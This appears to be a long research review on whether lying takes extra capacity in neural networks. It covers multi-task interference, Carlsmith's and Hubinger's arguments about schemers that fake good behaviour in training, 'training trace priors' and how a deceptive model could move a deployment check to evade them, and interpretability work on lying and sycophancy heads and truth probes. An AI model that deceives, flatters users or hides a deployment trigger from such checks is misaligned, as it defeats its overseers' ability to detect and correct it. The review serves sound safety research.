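A cue doesn't help if the shared weights are too few to do both jobs. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies networks in which one shared module feeds a separate output head for each task. It measures the module's capacity by its width, the number of values it passes to the heads. If each task needs only one value, a module as wide as the number of tasks can give each task its own, and the tasks neither help nor harm one another. In a narrower module, tasks must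 share values, which can improve a task or cause negative transfer, where training on one task makes another worse.

Wu and colleagues saw both effects in an LSTM, an older kind of language network, that learned six text-classification tasks. The shared network did best with a width of 100, while the best separate networks had a combined width of 1,205. Average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.1%, but accuracy at sorting questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

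A lie about a fact needs hardly any extra capacity, though. In Wu and colleagues' linear model, two tasks can share a module of width 1 if their solutions point in the same or opposite directions, because each output head can multiply the shared value by a positive or negative number. An honest answer and its denial are exact opposites, so a head that lies can use the same shared module as an honest head and reverse the sign.

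Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives a bound that makes the same point in bits. The information that a shared representation provides about each task's answer, added up over all tasks, is at most

shared capacity + total correlation.

Total correlation measures redundancy by adding up the information in each answer and subtracting the information in all the answers together. If the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, the honest answer contains 1 bit and so does the lie. Together they contain only 1 bit, because either one determines the other, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. To supply 1 bit to each task, the representation needs a capacity of 2 − 1 = 1 bit, the same as for the honest answer alone. The answers to two unrelated yes-or-no questions have a total correlation of 0, so the representation needs 2 bits.

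Gradient conflict can therefore be a poor measure of how much capacity a lie takes. In a simplified model where all quantities are normally distributed, Khan proves that suitably rescaled gradients conflict at the start of training whenever two tasks' answers are negatively correlated. An honest answer and its denial are perfectly negatively correlated, and their gradients conflict as strongly as possible. Yet storing the information for both tasks takes no more capacity than storing it for one.

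The details of an elaborate cover story, by contrast, may depend on things that an honest answer can ignore, such as what the listener already knows. The less the story has in common with the honest answer, the more capacity the network needs to produce both. Khan shows that if tasks are unrelated and each needs a fixed amount of information, capacity has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks, or performance on some of them will get worse. This could limit lying in a small network with no spare capacity, but it seems a weak constraint on a large language model that has to keep up a few false stories.

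### Do networks reuse what they have?

These calculations show that an efficient shared solution exists, but training may not find it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested how often networks use the same weights to do the same job. They trained a network, froze its weights, then trained a mask that switched off as many of them as possible while preserving one function. Comparing the masks for two functions showed which weights the functions shared.

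One network learned to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. It learned addition separately for each pair, although a single adder could have served both. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first pair, accuracy fell to 20% on that pair but remained at 94% on the other. In an LSTM, the corresponding figures were 2% and 100%.

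Another network learned to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on how similar the tasks are. They suggest that it is hard for a standard network to learn to send data from several places to one module and send the results back.

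They also trained a network on a series of image tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The network used fresh weights for each task and began to share weights only when it had no unused ones left, even though it could have learned to unscramble each new set of images and reused all the weights after that step.

This affects the argument about lying in two ways. A network with spare capacity may use more weights than it needs, so training may do little to discourage a lie just because it requires extra weights. A lie might also use its own copy of a computation that honest answers need, so the two could share a set of weights without sharing a world model. However, the networks were small, and most of the tests used artificial tasks. An ordinary language model is also closer to the case that encouraged sharing, because honest and dishonest answers use the same text input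 and output head. A camera predictor with an added reporter, as in Christiano's examples, has more opportunity to duplicate computation.

### Interference in language models

The training method strongly affects how much learning one task disrupts a language model's performance on others. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and coding. When they taught the tasks one after another with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, scores fell 23.1% below the original model's on average. Most of the drop came from logic, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%. When they mixed the four tasks together, supervised fine-tuning raised scores by 7.4%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of the model's own answers, raised scores by 24.9% when they taught the tasks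 one after another.

The weight changes suggest why. Fine-tuning's changes were more than a hundred times larger than reinforcement learning's, and they overlapped between tasks. Under reinforcement learning, the changes for different tasks were almost perpendicular, with cosines of around 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to how the method scores answers. It samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one relative to the group's average, so the scores add up to zero and anything the answers' gradients all share cancels out.

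If learning to lie for reward is like learning these tasks, a model could learn it through reinforcement learning with little damage to its other abilities, and training would put little pressure on it to stop lying. But Zhu and colleagues compared different subjects, such as algebra and coding. A truthful and a false answer to the same question are much more closely connected, so the weight changes from learning to give them may overlap more.

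Interference doesn't always fade as training goes on. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured two Llama models and found that gradients conflicted in sign between 56% and 62% of the time throughout training. The conflict was strongest in the first layers and declined with depth, ending 23.4 percentage points lower in the last layer than in the first. A lie that changes an answer after the model has computed it could avoid much of this conflict, since most of the added computation could sit in later layers. But *CAMFT* (2026) reports substantial conflict at every depth during full fine-tuning, though a few pairs of tasks accounted for most of it.

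Negative gradient alignment seems to predict real harm. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.84 between the effects predicted from gradients and the changes observed in a model that both interprets and generates images. None of these studies compared honest answers with lies, though that would be a fairly simple experiment.

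### The schemer's extra reasoning

The best argument that lying takes substantial extra computation concerns schemers, models that fake good behaviour in training. Carlsmith lists the additional reasoning a schemer has to do. It has to conclude that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act while people try to fool it with false opportunities. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to avoid discovery. Carlsmith expects a sophisticated model to find it easy to decide to do well in training, and considerably harder to do the checking.

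Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of the easy part, the decision to play along. Suppose a network performs 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and uses ten of them to conclude that it should play along. That takes up 0.1% of the computation it could have used on the task. The schemer may save some parameters by having a simpler goal, since it doesn't need to represent what its developers want as its own aim. But a capable model already has concepts such as honesty, and Carlsmith supposes that representing or pointing to one takes at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. For training to favor the schemer, that saving would have to matter more than the extra computation, which is a thousand times larger as a percentage.

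Hubinger reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He agreed that a deceptive model needs more computation, but argued that it doesn't need more complicated weights. It can work out what its developers want each time, using a world model that every capable system needs anyway, so the result takes up space in its activations but not in its weights. On his account, an honest model needs the right goal specified in its weights, while a deceptive one can have almost any long-term goal. Hubinger therefore expected a preference for simple models to favour deception and a preference for fast ones to count against it.

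Developers could try to strengthen the preference for speed, but Hubinger thought this would make models worse. One piece of evidence was a translation experiment in which the smallest network that could fit the training data performed worst on new data, and larger ones did better. A penalty on the computation used for each input might do less harm. It would encourage a model to answer easy questions directly, but Hubinger expected that deception could still be the easiest option on hard ones.

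The two estimates differ on how much a slightly simpler goal matters in training relative to a little extra computation, and nobody has measured this. Carlsmith admits that a schemer could do some of its reasoning in parallel with the task. It could also store the conclusion instead of working it out again, which would use weights or memory in place of computation.

Most everyday dishonesty, including sycophancy, doesn't require a model to plan long-term or recognise when it has left training. Christiano's imitator doesn't need these abilities either.

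There is some direct evidence that false answers take more work. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and counted the tokens they wrote while reasoning. A prompt told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care whether an answer is true. All three models used more tokens as liars than as truth-tellers. The idea came from the finding in psychology that people usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth.

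The bullshitter was a control that didn't need to find the truth and then avoid it, so Morales and colleagues expected it to use the fewest tokens. But like the liar, it used more tokens than the truth-teller in all three models. This makes it doubtful that the extra tokens came from suppressing the truth. The models may have used them to work out how to play an unusual role, or to choose among several acceptable letters when a truth-teller had only one. A model that has learned to lie through training might not need this deliberation.

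### Penalising machinery that training never uses

If extra computation is too small a disadvantage, developers could penalise hidden behaviour more directly. *Training Trace Priors*, a set of working notes, considers models that behave well throughout training and turn against people afterwards. The part of such a model that carries out the betrayal stays inactive during training, since otherwise people would notice the bad behaviour and correct it. The notes therefore propose penalising any part of a model that training never activates.

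The notes begin with a circuit of gates that output 0 or 1. The simplest penalty records how often each gate outputs 1 during training and favours gates that do so half the time. This would penalise a good dog detector if few training images contained dogs. A gentler version requires only that each gate produce each output some minimum number of times. With a million training images and a minimum of 100, a dog detector would pass if 1% of the images contained dogs, but a gate that would output 1 only after deployment would fail.

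In the bridge network, the penalty would target a lie saved for later. If c is always 0 in training, t − 1 is never positive, so the gate h₂ never becomes active and the penalty applies. If training sometimes rewards lies, h₂ is active whenever the bridge is open and the context calls for a lie, so the penalty doesn't affect it, just as it doesn't affect other useful gates.

A speed penalty would discourage different computations than the trace penalty would. The follow-up *training trace priors and speed priors* considers a circuit ten steps deep that includes a nine-step calculation whose result never changes in training. A penalty on depth wouldn't discourage this calculation, since it doesn't make the circuit any deeper. Training with the trace penalty would replace the calculation with a fixed value.

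The main objection is that a deceptive model could check whether it is in deployment using parts of the network that already do other work. Suppose the network learns to work like an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out one after another. It might consist of many similar blocks, each able to carry out any instruction. A loop that runs longer on some inputs than on others would shift all later instructions to different blocks. The deployment check would then run in different blocks on different inputs, and every block would also get plenty of ordinary use. The notes treat this as a very serious problem, because moving the check around might take only a few extra gates. They estimate that current versions of the penalty give only a few bits of pressure against deception.

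One commenter described a cruder way to defeat the version that requires equal use. A network could contain a mirror image of itself in which every neuron does the opposite, and choose between the two halves at random, so that each neuron would be active exactly half the time. This doubles the network's size, so a penalty on size would discourage it. The same commenter raised a harder problem, which is that a newly initialised network violates the penalty almost everywhere, so training might have to find some scrambled arrangement that satisfies it before learning anything useful. In that case, honest and deceptive models would both have adopted such an arrangement already, and the penalty would no longer distinguish between them.

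Deception may not need a separate part of the network. Another commenter gave the example of a model trained only on single-digit sums such as 1 + 3 that then correctly answers 10 + 2. The input is new, but the model may be using the same procedure as before. Similarly, a general procedure for getting approval could produce honest answers when people can check them and false ones when they can't, without activating any part of the network for the first time.

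Unused machinery is also common in ordinary models. Researchers writing in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, found that many of the connections between features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the features at either end were never active together. A trace penalty wouldn't necessarily count these connections, since they aren't individual weights or gates, but a rule that treated every unused connection as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

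### Fragile deceptive answers

Lying might also be harder if deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, and Gemini 3 Flash, on social dilemmas with one honest option and one deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either chose immediately or reasoned first.

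The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to choose immediately. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Yuan and colleagues then disturbed the answers by rewording the dilemma, having the model reason again from the start, or adding random noise to its activations. Deceptive recommendations flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The researchers conclude that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of the model's activation space.

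This result could be partly due to honesty being the more common answer. Suppose a model chose honesty at random 80% of the time, whatever the dilemma. If it answered again, it would flip 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones, even though neither kind was inherently more stable. Real models don't choose at random, but their rarer answers will tend to come from dilemmas where the decision was close.

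Some other results are harder to explain this way. Yuan and colleagues took cases where reasoning had changed the model's choice, half in each direction, and checked which option the model favoured after each sentence. Runs of sentences where it favoured deception were shorter than runs where it favoured honesty, even when it finally chose deception. In one Gemma model, activations were also less similar between pairs of deceptive answers (0.88) than between pairs of honest ones (0.94).

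However, the experiment measured advice, and advising someone to accept undeserved praise isn't itself a lie. The models also chose deception without being trained to. Training that rewarded the deceptive option across many wordings could make it the usual answer, and the honest answers might then be the ones that flip.

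## Do honest and dishonest answers pass through the same components?

If a lie can take as little as one extra gate, a dishonest answer should run through mostly the same components as an honest one. Since 2023, researchers have looked inside language models for the few components that differ, mainly among attention heads. They use ablation, patching and the logit lens. Patching copies a component's activations from one run of the model into another. The logit lens applies the model's output head to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

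### Wrong answers that appear late

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new text to label. In some prompts, all the example labels were wrong in a consistent way, as if someone had swapped the category names. In the early layers, accuracy measured with the logit lens was about the same whether the labels were right or wrong. Beyond a certain depth (between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, for most datasets), accuracy kept rising with right labels and fell with wrong ones.

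When the examples in its prompt had false labels, GPT-J labelled 37.4% of texts correctly on average across 14 datasets. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed everything after layer 16, accuracy rose to 47.7%. Zeroing only the late attention heads worked almost as well, while zeroing only the late blocks of neurons hardly helped. They traced the effect to heads that attend to similar examples earlier in the prompt and copy their false labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with false ones.

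GPT-J reached 65.5% with correct examples, and false examples lowered that by 28 points. Stopping early recovered only about 10 of those points, which supports a weaker claim than the one people often make, that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it. Copying labels is also closer to imitation than to lying, because in a text full of wrong labels, another wrong label is a good prediction.

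Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied a clearer case by prompting Llama-2-70B-chat to lie about easy true-or-false statements. Their best lying prompts brought accuracy below 5%. A model guessing at random would score about 50%, so a score this low requires the model to work out the truth and then give the opposite answer.

Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on the outputs of individual attention heads in honest runs also worked on lying runs, with accuracies as high as 90%. In later layers, some probes' accuracy on lying runs fell to 10%. A probe with 10% accuracy still tracks the truth, but with the sign reversed, as would happen if a gate flipped the answer.

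Patching gave similar results. Copying the heads' outputs in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Campbell and colleagues then left out one head at a time and found that only 46 made any difference. Copying the outputs of just these 46, or 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4% to 83%, compared with 96% for the honest model. Copying their outputs from a lying run into an honest one made the honest model lie, and its accuracy fell to 20%. They had chosen the heads using only 50 statements and a single pair of prompts, and the effect was weaker on some other topics, with accuracy reaching 72% for statements about companies but only 40% for inventions.

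*Can LLMs Lie?* switched heads off instead of copying them. It started with the head in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal reduced lying the most, then removed the head that reduced it most once the first was gone, and so on. With 12 of the model's 1,024 heads off, a prompt to lie produced no more wrong answers than a plain question did. When asked for made-up facts about Jeff Bezos, the intact model called him a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads off it called him the founder of Amazon.

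They also found that when the model lied, the formatting tokens before the reply picked up the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. The result then moved to the last token around layer 13. Blocking any of these steps made the model worse at lying, while comparable interventions had little effect on truthful answers.

These experiments support the premise that lying takes extra machinery, but in each case intervening on about 1% of the heads was enough to stop the lying. Some of those heads may not be specific to lying. A model that can't process the word "lie" in its instructions will answer honestly, even if everything else it would need for lying is intact. *Can LLMs Lie?* compared lying with plain truthful answers, not with following another instruction that changes the answer, such as replying in French. The 12 heads may therefore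 be part of how the model follows instructions.

### Heads that respond to false claims

Sycophancy is a better test because it doesn't require an instruction to lie. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user fails to detect the mistake or detects it and agrees anyway.

Pandey first ranks the heads. In each pair of prompts, a user gives an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in one prompt and right in the other. For each head, Pandey averages what it adds to the activations at the last token of the prompt, separately for wrong and right answers. The head's score is the length of the difference between the two averages. For example, if a head adds (3, 1) on average when the user is wrong and (0, −3) when the user is right, the difference is (3, 4) and the score is 5.

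A separate ranking uses prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false, with different trivia questions. Pandey then compares the top heads in the two lists, with the number taken from each set by the square root of the model's total number of heads. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so the comparison covers the top 15. The two lists shared 13 heads, while two random sets of 15 would share about one. Across twelve open-weight models from five developers, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

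The same head could still function differently in each task, so Pandey also traced the connections between heads. Path patching changes what one head passes to another, or directly to the output, and measures how much the answer changes. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects on sycophancy and on judging statements correlated at 0.993. Across the 216 connections that also mattered for instructed lying, the correlations between the three tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. Results were similar in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from a different developer. Correlations can be this high simply because the same few connections have large effects in every task and the rest have almost none, but that is still evidence that the tasks share a route through the model.

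In one experiment, setting the outputs of all 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the rate at which the model agreed with mistaken users from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging true and false statements went from 69% to 70%. Zeroing random heads with outputs of similar strength had a much smaller effect on how often the model agreed with mistaken users.

So the heads respond to falsehood in both tasks, but only correcting users depends on them. Without them, the model mostly stopped correcting users, with no measurable loss in its ability to judge whether a statement was true.

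This weakens the case that shared weights protect honesty. That case is strongest if honest replies and accurate judgements depend on the same components, because training that damaged one would then damage the other, and rewarding accuracy would keep the model honest. In Gemma-2-2B, training could weaken these 13 heads without reducing accuracy on true-or-false questions, so rewarding accuracy on those questions would not preserve them.

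### Further training and matters of opinion

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different post-training. The older model agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5%, yet the number of shared heads fell only slightly, from 57 of the top 72 to 51. Pandey also removed the direction in each model's activations that separates prompts where the user is wrong from prompts where the user is right. This raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. Pandey concludes that post-training masked the mechanism without removing it.

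That seems right, but the mask can't consist only of how the model uses this one direction. With the direction removed, the newer model's rate was about 30%, still below the older model's 39% with nothing removed. Meta's update presumably changed many other things too.

Results from other models suggest that the shared heads don't determine how honest a model is. Zephyr, a further-trained version of Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, but the correlation between the two head rankings was almost the same (0.848 in Zephyr and 0.846 in Mistral). The overlap also appears before post-training. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only been pretrained, 7 of the top 15 heads matched.

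In a more controlled test, Pandey trained a LoRA adapter on 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to make another version of Mistral-7B less sycophantic. The rate fell from 28% to 2%. After this training, removing the sycophancy direction reduced the model's separation of true from false statements by 18%, whereas before training it had caused no reduction. Teaching the model to correct users may therefore have tied its replies more closely to its judgement of statements, though this is a single training run on one small model. (A similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B has no matching measurement from before training.)

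Pandey also tested opinions, using claims with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads again ranked near the top in five models, but what they added to the activations was nearly perpendicular to what they added for factual claims. The cosine between the opinion direction and the directions for factual sycophancy and for judging statements was always below 0.14, while the top heads' outputs for those two factual tasks had average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 with each other. One head can therefore carry two unrelated signals. For example, if a head adds (1, 0) for a false claim and (0, 1) for a disagreeable opinion, a later component that reads only the first number will respond to the false claim but not to the opinion.

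The separation may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared factual and opinion sycophancy and found a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Detecting a falsehood and telling one

The model doesn't lie in the true-or-false task, which Pandey calls "factual lying". The task compares the model's activations on true and false statements that someone else has supplied. The sycophancy task also compares right and wrong claims, but with a user's belief attached. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, object that heads found in this way probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. On this reading, the large overlap shows that a model uses the same heads to detect a false claim whether or not a user endorses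 it, but doesn't identify the heads that make the model agree with the user.

Pandey tests actual lies with a third task that prompts the model to lie. The overlap with sycophancy is usually much smaller in this task.

| Model | Top heads compared | Shared by sycophancy and judging statements | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 (87%) | 6 (40%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 (62%) | 7 (27%) |
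| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 (75%) | 11 (34%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 (74%) | 25 (74%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 (72%) | 20 (62%) |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 (25%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 (71%) | 26 (36%) |

The median in the last column is 36%. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because the lying prompts contain an instruction to deceive and a specific false answer, while the honest prompts contain neither. A head could rank highly just because it responds to this difference in wording.

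Qwen3-8B has the highest overlap with instructed lying but fits Pandey's account least well. It agreed with mistaken users every time, and silencing the shared heads lowered its sycophancy by 61 points instead of raising it. Its accuracy on true-or-false statements was at chance (50%) before and after, so there was no accuracy to preserve. The shared heads seem to reduce agreement with users in Gemma-2-2B but promote it in Qwen3-8B.

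When Pandey switched off all 1,600 attention heads in Phi-4 and restored only the top shared one, sycophancy rose from 1% to 41%. But a network with a single working head is so far from normal that this result is weak evidence of what the head does in an intact model.

A head's score also measures how much its output changes, not how much the change affects the answer. In three small models, Pandey repeated the comparison by patching heads one at a time and ranking them by their effect on the answer. The top-15 lists still shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in the small Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B they shared only 3, which is more than chance would produce but a much smaller share than the 21 of 32 the original method found.

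In the largest models, the shared heads influence the answer but aren't necessary for it. In both 70-billion-parameter Llama models, copying the shared heads' activations from a run with a correct user into a run with a mistaken one restored about 13% of the difference between the two runs. Copying random heads' activations restored almost none. But replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on sycophancy. Pandey suggests that large models have backup routes that take over. If so, a lie in a large model wouldn't have to pass through this small set of heads, and a developer couldn't control lying by controlling them alone.

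The claim that models notice the error and "agree anyway" needs evidence from runs in which they agreed. The head rankings don't provide this, because they average over all prompts with a mistaken user. Gemma-2-2B agreed with the user on only 28% of those prompts, so most of the measured signal could come from runs in which it corrected the user.

Pandey separates honest from sycophantic runs in a logit-lens analysis. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between them peaks in the middle layers at more than twice its final size, and Mistral-7B shows a similar peak. Pandey takes this as a sign that the model settles on the right answer and then overrides it. But the peak only shows that the runs differ most in those layers, which could also happen if the sycophantic runs never favoured the right answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap grows until the last layer, with no sign of a late override.

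### Overridden or never retrieved

Whether a sycophantic answer is a lie depends partly on whether the model computes the truth while producing it. If the user's opinion stops the model from retrieving the right answer, the result looks more like an error than a lie, even though the weights still hold the fact.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's mistaken belief about the answer. On average, the models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time. The user's claims of expertise made almost no difference, but the models agreed more when the user said "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else.

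In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed no strong preference for any answer in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the model came to favour the user's answer if the prompt included the user's opinion, and the right answer if it didn't. Wang and colleagues describe this as opinion overriding knowledge, but "override" fits poorly because they also report that the model never forms a strong preference for the right answer when an opinion is present.

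To test for causation, they patched activations between runs with and without an opinion in the prompt. Patching from runs without an opinion reduced sycophancy, and patching the other way produced it. But in Llama-3.1-8B they patched layer 32, the last layer. By then the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so the patch mostly replaces one answer with another.

Chen and colleagues separated answer retrieval from sycophancy more carefully. They used three small models and kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user stated a false belief. They also made a control prompt with no user opinion, in which they swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. If the right answer, helium, moves from option D to option B, the model should change its answer from D to B because B is now correct. Components that matter in both cases are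 probably involved in retrieving an answer, while those that matter only when the user gives an opinion are probably involved in sycophancy.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion started to affect the last token's activations around layer 12, before retrieval began at layer 17. A few early attention heads carried the opinion. Probes could decode the user's answer from these heads but not the correct answer, and removing a small set of them eliminated most of the sycophancy while barely affecting accuracy on ordinary questions. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

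Honest and sycophantic answers passed through the same later heads, which carried the right answer when the model was honest and the user's answer when it was sycophantic. The difference came from an earlier signal that determined where those heads attended. Across the later heads, importance in the opinion prompts correlated at 0.85 with importance in the letter-swapping control, compared with 0.26 across the early heads.

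Chen and colleagues then tested whether the early heads respond to the opinion or just copy words from it. They replaced "hydrogen" with a description of the lightest element, used questions without lettered options, and had the user object after the model answered. In each case, 8 of the top 10 heads were the same as before.

When the user objected without suggesting an answer, as in "Are you sure?", only 4 of the top 10 heads matched. Some of the new heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This would be much closer to a lie, because the model would be using the truth in order to avoid saying it. However, the model had just given the correct answer, so the heads may have been encoding "what I said before" rather than "what is true". The experiment can't distinguish the two because the earlier answer was always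 correct.

Even within sycophancy, there seem to be at least two routes to a false answer. One misdirects retrieval, so the model may never form the right answer. The other may depend on having the right answer available. The logit lens can't establish whether the right answer is missing in the first route, because it detects only information already in a form the output head can use, and a model could represent the answer in some other form.

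### Neurons and features

Since one head can send unrelated messages, two tasks that share heads may share much less at a finer scale.

Some overlap also occurs between any two tasks. Pandey cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024) that models reuse components across different kinds of task. The top heads for sycophancy overlapped with those for unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, at 4 to 7 times the chance rate, and with those for tasks that involved judging correctness at 12 to 25 times. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the correctness judgement from the comparison task reduced the overlap from 13 heads to 5. So a fair part of the sharing is ordinary reuse, but some of it is more specific to truth.

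Pandey also compared the tasks at a finer level with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In four models, sycophancy and judging statements shared between 21 and 41 of their top 100 features. This is far above chance, but most of the top features differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy shared 41 features with judging statements and 24 with sentiment, so much of the overlap between sycophancy and judging statements may concern evaluation in general.

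The mechanism also involves more than heads. Pandey switched off 16 blocks of neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, one at a time. Switching off some of the later blocks strongly changed whether the model agreed with the user but hardly changed the signal from the shared heads.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. This matters for comparing tasks because finding one neuron active in both would mean little if networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron, as most researchers believed until recently. Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for that belief. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He attributes much of the apparent mixing of concepts to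 weak tools and to flaws in the design of early networks.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a test of how many neurons a model needs. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A map of how a large model produces a lie may therefore have many parts, even if each is easy to read.

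Knowing what a neuron adds to a model's output doesn't reveal whether the answer is honest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. A neuron that adds "Sydney" could contribute to both a true answer about Australia's largest city and a lie about its capital. It would add the same name in both answers, and only the combination of active neurons could distinguish the lie.

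Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. By contrast, 13 heads determined how often Gemma-2-2B corrected its users. The models and methods differ, but the two results suggest that changing what a model reports can take a much smaller intervention than changing what it knows.

Training may take advantage of this by redirecting existing neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their originals, neuron by neuron. Some of the fine-tuned models had hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. One case study concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. The paper also reports that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it.

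These neuron studies aimed to show that neurons are readable. A natural next step would be to compare honest and dishonest answers to the same questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing a model's computation through individual neurons. Researchers could use it on a model that answers a question truthfully in one prompt and falsely in another, to see how much of the computation the two answers share and where it differs.

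## Is there one internal signal for truth or many?

If a model uses a single internal signal for truth in all its statements, that signal should mark every lie as false, whether the model is lying about a bridge or flattering a user. A probe trained on lies about bridges would then also detect flattery. If the model has separate signals for different kinds of statement, that probe might miss flattery completely, even though the same weights produced both lies. Researchers test this by training a probe on one kind of statement and scoring it on another.

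### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements they have labelled true or false and record its activations at one layer. Each statement gives a list of numbers x, with 8,192 entries in Llama-3.3-70B. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b, so that the probability

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The list w is the truth direction. A simpler method, difference of means, takes the average activations for true statements, subtracts the average for false ones, and uses the result as w.

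AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

### The early disagreement

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues found a truth direction in a model's activations without using any labels. Their method turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and looks for a direction along which one scores as true and the other as false. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 fit this pattern, while 0.9 and 0.8 contradict each other, and 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but uninformative. Azaria and Mitchell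 (2023) trained a small neural network on a model's activations to predict whether statements were true, and it outperformed methods that used only the model's output. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, so that a single direction separates true from false.

Others doubted that these directions were general. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that probes often failed to transfer from one task to another.

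Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the failure on negations. In a simplified version, the model stores two numbers for each statement. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second equals the first for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones.

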